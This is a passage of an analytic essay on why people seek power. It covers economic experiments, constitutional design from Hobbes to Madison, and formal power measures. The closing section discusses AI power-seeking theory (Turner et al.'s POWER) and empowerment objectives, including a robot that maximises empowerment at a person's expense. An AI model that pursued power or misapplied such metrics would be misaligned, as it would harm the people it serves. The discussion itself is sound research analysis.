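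People who seek influence to gain independence may also be making a mistake. Leach, Weick and Lammers, in *Does influence beget autonomy?*, combined new data from 298 people with existing data from 498. People who lacked autonomy tended to lack influence too, but those with a great deal of influence did not have more autonomy than others. A head chef, for example, has to answer to the owner, the customers and the health inspector, and cannot go home when a junior cook is ill. Xenophon's Hiero, who ruled a whole city, similarly complained that his power restricted him.

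### Paying to set a stranger's earnings

Economists have tried to remove every practical reason for wanting power, to see whether people will still pay for it. *Preferences for Power* (Pikulina and Tergiman, 2017) describes a game in which only one of the two players makes decisions. If she does nothing, each player receives $12.30. If she pays a fee, which varies from round to round and goes up to $2, she can set the other player's earnings anywhere from nothing to $16.30, but she cannot increase her own.

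She might still pay because she wants the other player to be richer or poorer. The second part of the game tests for this. Suppose she paid $1 and gave the other player $5. She then chooses between that same result ($11.30 for herself and $5 for the other player) and $12.30 each. If she wanted the other player to have $5, she should choose the first result again. If she takes the equal split, she must have paid for the chance to decide, not for the result.

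About 28 per cent of the players valued power but showed no concern for what the other player got. They were willing to give up more than a tenth of their earnings to make the decision. Including players who cared about both power and the other player's earnings, about 36 per cent valued power. Another 47 per cent cared only about their own money. Players who cared about the other player's earnings nearly always gave the maximum, while those who cared only about power gave amounts across almost the whole range.

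Pikulina and Tergiman then changed the game to find out what these people were paying for. Hardly anyone paid merely for power when the other player was a charity, or when paying led a computer to pick the other player's earnings at random. So these people wanted to decide something for another person, not just to have a choice or some effect on what happened.

In *The Allures of Power*, Gidseg (2025) let players choose how much power to buy. Both players again start with $12.30, and one may spend up to $2 on power over the other's earnings. In some rounds, each dollar she spends lets her raise or lower the other's earnings by up to $2, so spending $1 lets her choose any amount from $10.30 to $14.30. If she then chooses $13.30, she has spent 50 cents more than she needed to. In other rounds, she can only raise the other's earnings, or only lower them.

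Gidseg sorted 193 students at the University of Arizona into four types by what they did over 11 rounds:

| Type | Share | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Capricious | 37% | Raised their partner's earnings at least once and lowered them at least once |
| Benevolent | 28% | Bought power more than once and never lowered their partner's earnings |
| Selfish | 24% | Bought power once or never |
| Malevolent | 10% | Bought power more than once and never raised their partner's earnings |

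On average, players left about a quarter of their options unused. Even when they could move earnings in either direction, and so could not have bought the wrong kind of power, they left 13 per cent unused. Gidseg also had them play for worthless points, and 132 of the 193 students still changed their partner's points at least twice. Benevolent players bought about as much control over points as over money. Malevolent players bought much less control over points than over money, but only if they had played for money first, which suggests that some of them wanted power as a means of hurting their partner.

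Boredom might explain these results, since in each of the 22 rounds a student could only spend a few cents or do nothing. Gidseg made every student pass a quiz on the rules and found that they did not waste less money in later rounds. This is good evidence that they were not confused, but it isn't evidence against boredom, which should get worse as the rounds go on.

Gidseg (2026) reports in a later summary, *Allures of Power Data*, that 86 per cent of the students met at least one of her tests for valuing power itself, and that 49 per cent bought more power than they needed. But she now calls the evidence on unused options "suggestive" and says she cannot fully rule out other explanations. Her 86 per cent is much higher than Pikulina and Tergiman's 36 per cent, probably in part because each student made many decisions and so had many chances to meet one of several tests.

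Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025), in *Who wants Power?*, recruited 1,800 people online in the United States, Mexico, Britain, Germany, Poland and Portugal. For each participant, they first looked for two equally appealing ways to divide points between two strangers. A participant might, for example, like giving one stranger 3,000 points and the other 1,400 exactly as much as giving them 2,000 each. They then asked how much the participant would pay to choose between these two divisions for a new pair of strangers instead of letting someone else choose. Since the participant likes both divisions equally, she has no reason to care which one the other person picks.

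The researchers found such a pair of divisions for each of 1,514 people. Of these, 41.4 per cent gave up points to keep the decision (8.2 per cent of their points on average), 39.8 per cent would give up nothing either way, and 18.8 per cent gave up points to avoid deciding. People who gave up more to decide cared less about equality and had more favourable views of strong leaders and military rule. The choice was private, so they were not giving up points to impress anybody.

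### Why the results seem to conflict

Lammers's results suggest that people do not want influence over others, but the economists found many who would pay for it. An experiment in *Decision Rights* (Neri and Rommeswinkel, 2014) helps explain the difference. Players were paired in a game where one decision set both players' earnings. The first player bid for the right to make that decision, and if the bid failed, the second player made it.

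Winning gave the first player freedom (his preferences determined his own earnings), power (his preferences determined the other player's earnings) and protection from interference (the other player's preferences did not determine his earnings). Neri and Rommeswinkel varied how much of each he would get and observed how his bids changed. They also measured each player's attitude to risk, because a cautious player might bid high just to make his earnings more certain.

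In an experiment by Neri and Rommeswinkel, players valued the right to decide at more than it was likely to earn them. The extra was about 20 per cent of the difference between the best and worst results. Dislike of interference best explained the behaviour of 56 to 77 per cent of players, depending on the version of the game and the method of analysis. The researchers found only weak evidence that players enjoyed power over others or freedom of choice.

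In this game, if a player loses the right to decide, someone else controls his earnings. In the other economists' games, the other player can never touch the decider's earnings, so a person who only wants to be left alone has no reason to pay for that right. Suppose Karim values freedom from interference at 60 and power over the other cooks at 15. He would pay up to 75 to be head chef, and four-fifths of that would be for his independence. But if he already had a food stall where nobody bothered him, he would still pay up to 15 for power over other cooks. Neri and Rommeswinkel would class him as a man who dislikes interference, while Pikulina and Tergiman would class him as a man who likes power, and both descriptions would be correct.

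The two studies may still disagree somewhat, since Neri and Rommeswinkel could have found a stronger taste for power and did not. But in their experiment, chance determined which result each player would prefer. Pikulina and Tergiman's players lost interest in power when a computer chose the amount, so people may enjoy power less when the decision does not feel like their own.

The experiments also differed in how much power people had if they didn't pay for it. Gomez-Martinez and Herz point out that Pikulina and Tergiman's players always have some influence over the other person and can only pay for more. In their own experiment, people who don't pay have no influence at all. Their 41.4 per cent is therefore the share of people who want some power over strangers rather than none, not the share who want more power than they already have.

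### From students to rulers

These experiments involve very small sums. Gidseg paid each student for one round chosen at random from 50, so each dollar a student spent on power reduced her expected earnings by only two cents. Someone who will give up two cents to control a stranger's points might not give up an evening, let alone risk her life. She could raise or lower her partner's payoff by at most $8. He could not argue, vote her out or attack her, so the experiment offered little to the kind of person Nietzsche described, who enjoys resistance.

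A ruler's power also brings money, safety and fame, and losing it may be fatal. The economists deliberately removed all of this from their experiments, so they could not measure how much it matters. Gomez-Martinez and Herz say their experiment cannot compare the strength of the two kinds of motive. The experiments also cannot show whether the desire for power ever ends, because none of them let people keep gaining power for years.

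Rulers are not a random sample of students, either. Suppose 10 people in a town of 100 enjoy controlling others, and half of them run for office, while only 5 per cent of the other 90 do. Just over half of the candidates will then enjoy control, compared with a tenth of the town. Gidseg also found that personality, politics and background did not help predict who would be benevolent, so voters may have trouble identifying the benevolent candidates.

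Lasswell, however, came to think that people who care intensely about power often fail to reach the top, at least in a democracy, because they alienate the people whose help they need. If so, rulers may want power for its own sake less than the candidates they defeated. Only evidence about actual politicians could settle this, but it would be hard to separate their love of power from their desire for the other things office gives them.

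### How much of this fits Hobbes?

About 40 per cent of Gomez-Martinez and Herz's sample would pay nothing for power once it had no use. These people are like Hobbes's moderates. The figure is not an estimate of how often people in general seek power as a means, since someone who pays for useless power in a laboratory may still seek power mostly as a means in the rest of her life.

Hobbes's moderates want something close to freedom from interference, but for the sake of safety. Neri and Rommeswinkel's players disliked another person's control even after accounting for the money and the risk. They seem to value independence partly for its own sake, with power as a means to it. Hobbes's argument covers this case because it applies to any end. But people who value independence don't need to rule anyone if they can secure it in another way, so this preference gives the domination claim little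 support.

The 28 to 41 per cent who paid just to decide for a stranger value power as more than a means. They resemble Hobbes's lovers of glory, and his argument works even if such people are a minority. Gidseg's students paid no more when their partner would learn what they had done, but this does not count against Hobbes, because glory as he defined it needs no audience.

Hobbes has more trouble explaining the 18.8 per cent who paid to avoid deciding. He attributed the restless desire for power to all mankind, but these people gave up money to have less of it. They may want plenty of power over their own lives and dislike being responsible for strangers. But in that case they want only some kinds of power, and will pay to be rid of other kinds.

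## Should constitutions assume that officials will seek power?

Hobbes wanted people to escape their dangerous neighbours by submitting to a sovereign with unlimited power. In section 93 of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke compared people who accept an absolute ruler to people who avoid polecats and foxes but think it safe to be "devoured by lions". The main target of his two *Treatises* was Robert Filmer, another defender of absolute kings. Locke did not name Hobbes in this passage, but the objection applies to both.

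Locke pointed out that an agreement to obey an absolute monarch puts everyone under the law except one man, who keeps all the freedom he had in the state of nature and gains a great deal of power. A subject can go to court if a neighbour robs him, but he has no judge if the king does, so he is still in the state of nature with the king. Locke added in section 137 of the Second Treatise that it is worse to face one man who commands 100,000 others than to face 100,000 separate men.

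Hobbes could reply that a king will look after his subjects because his own wealth and strength come from theirs. Locke answered that a farmer also stops his animals from hurting each other, but he does it out of love for himself, because they work for him. A king with the same motive would protect his subjects only while they were useful to him.

None of this shows that an absolute king is worse than a civil war. Locke's objection is strongest if people have a third choice, a government that can protect them from each other without becoming a greater danger itself. The writers who tried to design such a government mostly shared Hobbes's low expectations of people who want power, but applied them to rulers too.

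### Setting power against power

In his 1741 essay *Of the Independency of Parliament*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume accepts the maxim that anyone designing a government should suppose every man a knave who cares only about his private interest. The design should then make his greed and ambition serve the public, because otherwise people can rely only on their rulers' good will. Hume admits it is strange that a maxim should be "true in politics" and "false in fact".

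He explains it partly by how parties affect their members. A man acting alone usually behaves decently because he cares what others think of him, but a party member knows his own side will approve of whatever helps the party, and he soon learns to ignore the other side's complaints. Assemblies also decide by majority, so 51 selfish members out of 100 can make the assembly act as if it had no honest members.

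Montesquieu thought people before society were too timid to attack anyone, but in Book XI of *The Spirit of the Laws* he says that everyone who has power tends to abuse it and keeps going until he meets a limit. His remedy was to arrange the government so that "power should be a check to power". He thought this required more than dividing the work between several offices. Venice had separate bodies for making laws, carrying them out and judging cases, but the same class of nobles filled all three, so he thought they were almost a single power. He also thought the executive needed the right to reject laws, because he expected a legislature that nobody could restrain to become despotic.

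James Madison, one of the main designers of the United States Constitution, defended it in 1788 while the states were deciding whether to accept it. In *The Federalist 48*, he argues that power has "an encroaching nature" and that written limits, which he calls "parchment barriers", do not contain it. He cites Virginia, whose constitution required the three branches to be separate. Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of the state, reported that the governor and judges depended on the legislature for their pay, and that the legislature had taken over much of their work. He wrote that 173 despots, the number of legislators, would be as oppressive as one. Madison also cites Pennsylvania, where an official council found that the legislature had violated the right to trial by jury and changed judges' salaries that the constitution had fixed.

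Madison was arguing for a particular constitution and picked his own examples, so they are weak evidence for a general law about power. They do show that a written limit can fail when the people it protects have no way to enforce it.

His solution, in *The Federalist 51*, is to give each official both the constitutional means and a personal motive to resist the others. The president's veto is an example. A bill needs a majority in both houses of Congress, but the president can veto it, and two-thirds of each house can override the veto. For simplicity, suppose Congress is a single house of 100 members, so that a bill needs 51 votes to pass and 67 to override a veto.

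Some members of Congress want to take away the president's right to dismiss customs officers so that they can give the jobs to their friends. The president wants to keep this right, because officers he cannot dismiss have less reason to obey him. Sixty members vote for the bill, he vetoes it, and they are seven votes short of overriding him. Later he vetoes the army's budget to make Congress drop an inquiry into his brother. This time 80 members vote to override him, and the army gets its money. Madison had been wary of a veto that nobody could override, partly because a president might abuse it in this way.

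The president also has to want to use his veto. Suppose the right to dismiss officers is worth 30 to him, and a veto would lose him popularity worth 10. Vetoing the bill leaves him 20 better off. But if Congress could punish him with a pay cut worth 25, a veto would leave him 5 worse off, so he would sign. This is why Madison wanted the members of each branch to depend as little as possible on the other branches for their jobs and pay. The president in this example defends the constitution only to keep his own office worth having. If he cared more about a pension that Congress could refuse him, his ambition would be just as strong but would benefit the public much less.

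Hobbes objected that somebody must judge whether a ruler has overstepped a limit, and that this judge will be the real sovereign. In the customs dispute, nobody has to settle who is right, because the old law stays in force until enough people agree to change it. Montesquieu saw that powers which check each other might do nothing, but he thought events would force them to act together, whereas Hobbes would have expected them to fight. Madison had called the division of power between the states and the federal government a second security for the people's rights, but in 1861 eleven states went to war with the federal government.

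### Planning for the worst

Hume's maxim is that designers should plan, as a precaution, as if every official accepted the accumulation claim and acted on it. A bank takes the same kind of precaution when it counts the money in its tills every evening, without accusing its cashiers of theft. The precaution can be sensible even if most officials do not seek power. In the experiments on why people want power, for instance, many people would pay nothing to control a stranger's earnings.

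Suppose a country has 100 officials, of whom 5 are knaves, and each knave would do 100 units of harm if nobody checked him, for a total of 500. Checks reduce the harm each knave can do to 10, but they also cause delays that do 2 units of harm for every official, honest or not. The total is then 50 + 200 = 250, so the checks are worth having even though 95 per cent of the officials didn't need them. But if there is only one knave, the total harm is 100 without checks and 210 with them.

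The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan applied this way of thinking to taxes in *The Power to Tax* (1980). They asked which taxes citizens should allow if the government will always raise as much money as it can. Hobbes used the name Leviathan for the power that protects people, but *The Threat of Leviathan*, a chapter in an earlier book by Buchanan, points out that people now use the word only to complain about government and its growth.

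Suppose, to illustrate the model, that a country's people earn 1,000 when there are no taxes. A general tax at rate t discourages work and reduces their earnings to 1,000(1 − t), so it raises 1,000t(1 − t). Revenue peaks at a rate of 50 per cent, when the government collects 250 and earnings have fallen by half. Now suppose the constitution allows only a tax on wine. People would spend 400 on wine if it were untaxed, and wine sales shrink in the same way as the rate rises, so the government can collect at most 100. If the roads and courts people need cost 100, and the constitution can make the government spend the money on them, the wine tax pays for them in full and leaves the government nothing to waste.

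An honest government would do better with the general tax, which could raise the same 100 at a rate of about 11 per cent and reduce earnings by only 113. The wine tax has to be set at 50 per cent and reduces wine sales by 200. Limiting the government to a wine tax is therefore a form of insurance, and people whose rulers turn out to be honest will have borne the extra loss unnecessarily. The Freeman's *Is Every Man a Knave?* explains why Brennan and Buchanan thought the limit worthwhile. Even a few knavish acts can do great damage, and a constitution that allows an energetic leader to suspend it will not survive an ambitious demagogue.

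Brennan and Buchanan's model is only partly right as a prediction. *Has Leviathan Been Bound?* (Caplan 2001) models parties that want as much power as possible but have to win imperfect elections. Caplan's model implies that both parties will make government larger when they are more confident of winning. Data from the American states confirmed this, but also gave some support to the rival view that parties want different things because they have different ideologies.

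A rule that guards against one danger can increase another. If a president needs a two-thirds vote to send troops anywhere, he will find it harder to start a foolish war and also harder to stop an invasion. Vermeule argues in *Optimizing Constitutionalism* that people who design constitutions should reject one-sided arguments and consider all the relevant risks together. In a review of Vermeule's work, Turley (2015) was not persuaded that constitutions should give up precautionary rules. Vermeule seems right in principle, since the country with one knave is better off without checks. But there is good reason to lean towards caution, because nobody writing a constitution knows how many knaves will hold office over the next two centuries, and a knave who gets enough power may abolish whatever would have restrained his successors.

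### Do officials defend their offices?

Madison's mechanism requires officials to care about the power of their own branch. The legal scholar Daryl Levinson argued in 2005, in *Empire-Building Government in Constitutional Law*, that officials gain little from enlarging it. A senator's salary does not rise when Congress acquires a new power, and her voters care more about their taxes and roads than about the power of Congress. She also shares any new power with the other members. If Congress gained the right to dismiss customs officers, for example, her share of it would be about 1/535, and few members would risk a fight with a popular president for that.

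The law article *Beyond Powers and Branches in Separation of Powers Law* argues that a branch is made up of individuals and smaller institutions whose incentives do not neatly match those of the branch. Madison's theory fits the president better, because one person holds the whole office and gets most of the benefit from defending it.

Hume thought the British House of Commons could have taken all the king's other powers one at a time, because it alone could grant him money and could attach conditions to each grant. Ancient writers who believed that people are never satisfied with power would have predicted this. Hume argued that it had not happened because many members wanted the well-paid offices that the king could give them, so their individual interests restrained the Commons as a body. Madison wanted to prevent this kind of dependence between branches, and it did not protect the monarchy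 permanently. By the middle of the nineteenth century, the monarch could no longer keep ministers whom the Commons opposed.

Levinson and Richard Pildes went further in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), arguing that the main competition in American government is between parties rather than branches, as The Law School Magazine's *A Theory of Government Reenvisioned* reports. Suppose Congress has 100 members and the president starts spending money it has not approved. If all the members care about the rights of Congress, they will pass a bill to stop him and easily override his veto. If they care only about their party, and 60 of them belong to his, the bill will get 40 votes and fail.

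Surprisingly, the bill fails even when only 40 members belong to the president's party. The other 60 pass it, he vetoes it, and they are again seven votes short of overriding him. The president can use the veto to defend what he takes from Congress, as well as to stop Congress from taking his customs officers. Montesquieu's complaint about Venice, that separate bodies drawn from the same group are almost one power, applies here too.

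Parties can still restrain each other. The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) counts this as a real check but distinguishes it from Madison's, which required members of Congress to defend Congress no matter who was president. The opposing party's check is weakest when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, which is also when a president has the best chance of taking more power.

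Officials do sometimes put their institution first. President George W. Bush appointed both Attorney General John Ashcroft and his deputy, James Comey, but they resisted White House pressure to approve a surveillance programme they thought was unlawful. In 1946 Congress reorganised its committees and strengthened its supervision of the executive, which is hard to explain by either party's interests. But Ashcroft and Comey were defending their department's standards against their own president, and the congressional example is old. This kind of loyalty seems real but too unreliable for a constitution to depend on it alone, at least in Congress.

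This is a serious problem for Madison but a smaller one for Hume. Hume's knave follows his own interest, which Hume knew often lay with a party. A designer who agrees with Levinson and Pildes could still set ambition against ambition, for example by giving the minority party the right to open inquiries.

### Can checks create the knaves they assume?

The Swiss economist Bruno Frey made a different objection in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997). He thought many people behave well because they feel a duty to their community, and that laws that treat them as cheats weaken this feeling. If he is right, Hume's maxim may be false when people adopt it, but laws based on it may make it truer by weakening people's sense of duty.

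The best-known evidence for this kind of effect comes from a survey that Frey carried out with Felix Oberholzer-Gee in 1993. They interviewed residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that was a possible site for a nuclear waste store, and 50.8 per cent said they would accept it. When the interviewers asked again but added a yearly payment to every resident, only 24.6 per cent said yes. Larger offers changed hardly anyone's mind. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that people who had been willing to accept the store out of duty were not willing to accept it for money.

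This is striking evidence about payments, but constitutions are a very different case. The villagers were asked about a single sacrifice, and half of them would have refused it anyway. The survey did not test how people respond to a check, such as a veto or an audit. Officials have also usually sought their jobs, and they know about the checks before they start. Frey had evidence closer to politics, since people in the Swiss cantons with the most direct democracy seemed to evade less tax. Being trusted with more decisions may have made these citizens more honest, or they may have been more willing to trust each other with decisions because they were already honest.

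*In defense of knavish constitutions*, an article in the journal *Public Choice*, offers two replies. The first is that every constitution creates knaves, because politics itself does. Hume's account of how party approval replaces honour supports this. The second is that constitutions with constraints cultivate virtue better than those without. For example, an honest minister may find it easier to stay honest when her rivals can't win by cheating.

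Checks could also be worth having even if they turned some honest officials into knaves. In the country with 100 officials and 5 knaves, checks reduced the total harm from 500 to 250. They would have to create another 25 knaves, each doing 10 units of harm, to bring the total back to 500. In Wolfenschiessen, the offer of money cut the number of willing residents by about half. If checks turned half of the 95 honest officials into knaves, the country would be better off without checks. But a villager who turns down a nuclear waste store has not become a knave, and the survey gives no reason to expect that an honest official will become one because somebody can veto her decisions.

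## Can power be measured without saying what it is for?

Anyone who divides power between offices, as Madison did, needs some idea of how much each office has. Social scientists have proposed formulas for measuring power since the 1950s, and AI researchers now have formulas for the power of machines and of the people who use them. A formula that did not mention anyone's ends would help to test the usefulness claim, because researchers could check whether people with more power do better at whatever they are trying to do.

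### Influence and what it costs

Dahl's formula compares two probabilities:

A's power over B = P(B acts if A intervenes) − P(B acts if A does not)

Suppose a factory owner will fit a smoke filter with probability 0.7 if the mayor asks him to and 0.2 if she doesn't. Her power over him in this matter is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

The number describes one request to one person, and she might have no power over the wages he pays. To compare her with a bishop who can shift the behaviour of a thousand people by 0.1 each, someone has to decide how much each person and each action matters. Dahl thought the answer would depend on the purpose of the research. He also saw that good guessing can score as power under the formula. If a senator finds out how the Senate will vote and takes that side, the bills he supports will nearly always pass, though he has influenced nobody.

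The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1962 that a measure of power should also include what it costs A to use it and what it would cost B to refuse. Suppose the filter is worth 100 to the mayor, but she has to offer the owner a tax cut worth 30 before he will take her request seriously. On average she gains 0.5 × 100 − 30 = 20. If the tax cut has to be 60, she loses 10, though Dahl's formula still gives 0.5. An economist could calculate the cost of her power without knowing what she wants, but would need to know that to judge whether the power is worth using.

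### Votes

In 1954 Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a measure of power for bodies whose members have different numbers of votes. They imagined the members backing a motion one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, the pivotal member is the one whose votes turn a losing group into a winning one.

Shapley–Shubik index = orders in which the member is pivotal ÷ all possible orders

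Suppose Alma has 50 votes in a company, Boris has 49 and Cleo has 1, and a motion needs 51.

| Order of joining | Running total | Pivotal member |
|---|---|---|
| Alma, Boris, Cleo | 50, 99, 100 | Boris |
| Alma, Cleo, Boris | 50, 51, 100 | Cleo |
| Boris, Alma, Cleo | 49, 99, 100 | Alma |
| Boris, Cleo, Alma | 49, 50, 100 | Alma |
| Cleo, Alma, Boris | 1, 51, 100 | Alma |
| Cleo, Boris, Alma | 1, 50, 100 | Alma |

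Alma is pivotal in four of the six orders, so her index is 2/3. Boris and Cleo have 1/6 each.

In 1965, the lawyer John Banzhaf counted groups instead of orders. For each winning group, he identified the members without whom it would no longer win.

Normalised Banzhaf index = winning groups that need the member ÷ the sum of these counts for all members

Three groups can win here: Alma and Boris, Alma and Cleo, and all three together. All three groups need Alma. Only the first needs Boris, and only the second needs Cleo, because the group of three could lose either Boris or Cleo and still win. The counts are 3 for Alma, 1 for Boris and 1 for Cleo, so their indices are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

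Boris's 49 votes give him no more power than Cleo's single vote gives her, because either of them can give Alma the one extra vote she needs, and their combined 50 votes can't win without her. If a motion needed 52 votes, Alma and Cleo couldn't pass it together. Boris would then have as much power as Alma, and Cleo would have none.

It is less obvious whether Alma's power is 2/3 or 3/5. Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover argued in *The Measurement of Voting Power* (1998) that Banzhaf's approach suits questions about who influences whether a motion passes, while Shapley and Shubik's suits questions about how the winners will divide a prize. If they are right, we have to know what the votes are for before choosing an index.

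Neither index depends on what the members want. If Alma and Boris are married and always vote together, Cleo's vote never matters, but her index stays the same. Ignoring preferences is reasonable for someone writing a constitution, who cannot know what alliances people will form in fifty years. But it makes the indices a poor guide to power in a legislature whose members vote with their party, as Levinson and Pildes say members of Congress do.

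### Power and luck

Cleo might get everything she wants even if her vote never matters. The philosopher Brian Barry wanted to separate this kind of success from power. Lukes and Haglund (2005) explain in *Power and Luck* that he defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the increase in that probability if you try. For Barry, a person has more power the more opposition she can overcome.

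Suppose Alma and Boris each decide how to vote by tossing a coin. A motion that Cleo favours passes 25 per cent of the time without her vote and 50 per cent of the time with it, so her luck is 25 per cent and her decisiveness is the 25 percentage points her vote adds. If Alma and Boris always want what she wants, her luck is 100 per cent and her decisiveness is zero. Her power is the same in both cases, because Barry considered all the ways the others might vote. Cleo's vote decides the outcome in one of the four ways Alma and Boris might vote, when Alma is for the motion and Boris is against it, while Alma's vote decides it in three of the four ways Boris and Cleo might vote.

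Keith Dowding extended the idea to whole classes of people. He called capitalists "systematically lucky", because governments that need a healthy economy tend to do what suits business without being asked. Lukes and Haglund object that governments do this because they know how investors will behave, so investors constrain them by carrying on as usual. They conclude that no concept of power is free of value judgements, and that calling an advantage luck takes it out of politics.

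Their general conclusion may be too strong, since the calculation about Cleo doesn't depend on anyone's politics. But they are right that Barry's formula requires deciding what counts as trying. If an investor who moves his money abroad is trying to influence the government, its fear of him is a result of his power, but if only lobbying counts as trying, that fear is his luck.

### Counting options

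Economists have faced a similar choice in measuring freedom. In 1990 Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu started from three conditions for ranking sets of options by the freedom they offer: all sets with only one option offer equal freedom, two options offer more freedom than one, and adding the same new option to two sets does not change which offers more. They proved that the only way to meet all three conditions is to rank sets by the number of options. They were unhappy with this result because counting ignores how good or how different the options are.

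David Kreps had taken another approach in 1979. He considered someone who has to choose a set of options now and will pick one of them later, when she knows what she wants. The value of the set is

V = Σ p(s) × max u(x, s)

where p(s) is the probability that she will turn out to have taste s, and max u(x, s) is the value of the best option in the set for someone with that taste.

For example, suppose a traveller has a 60 per cent chance of wanting the sea tomorrow and a 40 per cent chance of wanting the mountains. Going where she wants is worth 10 to her, and going anywhere else is worth nothing. A ticket to any of five equally good beaches is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. A ticket to either one beach or one mountain is worth 10, because she can use it whichever she wants. By Pattanaik and Xu's count, the beach ticket gives her more freedom, because it offers five options instead of two. Kreps's formula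 gives a more sensible answer, but it requires a list of things she might want and a probability for each.

### Empowerment and POWER

The two main measures of an AI agent's power differ in much the same way. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, observe that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no bottle to open. They think people value being prepared, and they measure preparedness by what they call empowerment, an idea that Polani and two other colleagues introduced in 2005. It is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry to its own sensors at a later time:

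empowerment = max I(S; A)

A is the agent's action or planned series of actions, and S is what it senses afterwards. Their mutual information, I(S; A), is the number of bits someone would learn about A by seeing only S. The maximum is taken over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, because the aim is to measure what it could do rather than what it does.

If every action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. A robot that can reach eight rooms has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment, and a robot locked in one room has none. If a coin toss decides which of two rooms a robot ends up in, the robot also has none, because its actions make no difference. Empowerment is therefore close to Pattanaik and Xu's count of options, with a correction for chance.

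Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, averaged over goals instead, much as Kreps averaged over tastes. They represented each possible goal by a reward function R, which gives every state of the world a number. For each R, they took V(s), the largest total reward an agent could collect starting from state s. A reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its full value, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Their measure, which they call POWER, is

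POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)]

over the reward functions in some chosen distribution. They subtract R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent cannot change where it already is. The fraction (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose the reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. In a state the agent can never leave, it gets the same reward r at every step. Its discounted future rewards total γr + γ²r + γ³r + … = γr/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves r, which averages 1/2, so the state has a POWER of 1/2.

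Now suppose the agent can either stay where it is or move in one step to a second state and stay there. It will settle in whichever state has the higher reward, so its POWER is the average of the larger of two random numbers. The chance that both are below x is x², so the larger one has a probability density of 2x. Its average is the integral of 2x² from 0 to 1, which is 2/3.

With k lasting options, all one step away, POWER is k/(k + 1). The second option adds 1/6, but the tenth adds less than 1/100. If each new option took the same effort to acquire, an agent with goals like these would soon do better to use the options it had than to acquire more. So the accumulation claim does not follow, even on a measure that always rises with more options.

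POWER also depends on how long an option lasts. If the agent had to leave the second state after one step, its POWER would fall from 0.67 to about 0.58 for γ close to 1. Its empowerment would still be one bit, since it could still reach two states. Turner and colleagues add that empowerment depends on how many steps ahead one looks. In one of their examples, it keeps changing as the number of steps switches between odd and even, and never settles on one value.

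But POWER depends on the choice of reward functions. If the only state with any reward is the inescapable one, that state has the highest POWER. POWER also assumes that the agent always finds its best action. By this standard, anyone who can choose a lottery ticket has the power to win, because one of the tickets is the winner. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version that uses the best plan the agent knows about.

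| | Dahl's measure | Voting indices | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there another agent? | Yes, B | Yes, the other voters | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Does resistance count? | Yes, if it makes B less likely to act | Yes, opponents can defeat a motion | Only as part of the surroundings | Only as part of the surroundings |
| Which goals does it average? | None, the researcher picks one action | None, members only want to win the vote | None | All reward functions in a distribution |
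| Who chose the weights? | The researcher, when adding up people or actions | The index's inventors, who weighted all orders or all groups equally | The researcher, by choosing the sensors and the number of steps | The researcher, by choosing the distribution |

Dahl measured power-over, while empowerment and POWER measure power-to. A castaway with ten beaches to live on could have a POWER of 10/11 and have no power over anyone. If other people fenced off nine of the beaches, her POWER would fall to 1/2, just as it would if the sea washed those beaches away. The formula therefore cannot settle whether an agent that seeks POWER will try to control others, and Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when it would. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the usual formula for empowerment does not extend directly to several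 interacting agents.

### Measuring human power for machines to increase

Some researchers want AI systems to increase the power of the people who use them, hoping that a machine could then be helpful without having to guess what anyone wants. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained a programming assistant with this aim. It learned to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer had a real decision to make. In a test with 18 people, 78 per cent preferred it to a standard assistant, and they accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often. This is encouraging for such a small test, but the training used predictability as a rough stand-in for empowerment, and people may simply like shorter suggestions.

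A machine that pursues a measure of power will also act on the measure's flaws. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe a person with three steps to take, four possible goals, and a board of seven switches unrelated to those goals. A robot can make either the switches or the routes to the goals work, but not both.

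If the switches work, she can flip one of the seven or do nothing at each of the three steps, which allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. If the routes work, she can reach any of the four goals at step one, two or three, or reach none of them, which allows only 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised her empowerment would therefore make the switches work rather than the routes, leaving her unable to get anything she might want.

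Someone would have to tell the robot what people care about before it could know to ignore the switches, as a defender of empowerment might say it should. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses empowerment to evaluate AI agents without setting them goals, but recommends combining it with measures of task success.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed a measure of human power that does refer to goals. In a revised version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they derive the formula from a list of conditions, for example that adding an impossible goal should not change a person's power:

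I = log₂ Σ Cᵍ^ζ

Cᵍ is roughly the probability that the person would reach goal g if she tried, discounted for delay, and the sum is over all the goals she might have. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, with a suggested value of 2, so reliable options count for more than doubtful ones. At ζ = 2, someone who can be sure of reaching whichever of two goals she chooses has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power, while someone with a 50 per cent chance at each of four goals has log₂ (4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

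This measure also allows for human mistakes. Suppose a woman facing a panel of buttons is ten times as likely to press the one she wants as any other single button. With 3 buttons she has 1.06 bits of power, with 9 she has 1.47, and with 30 she has only 0.98, because she often presses the wrong one. A robot maximising this measure would give her about nine buttons, while one maximising empowerment would give her as many as it could.

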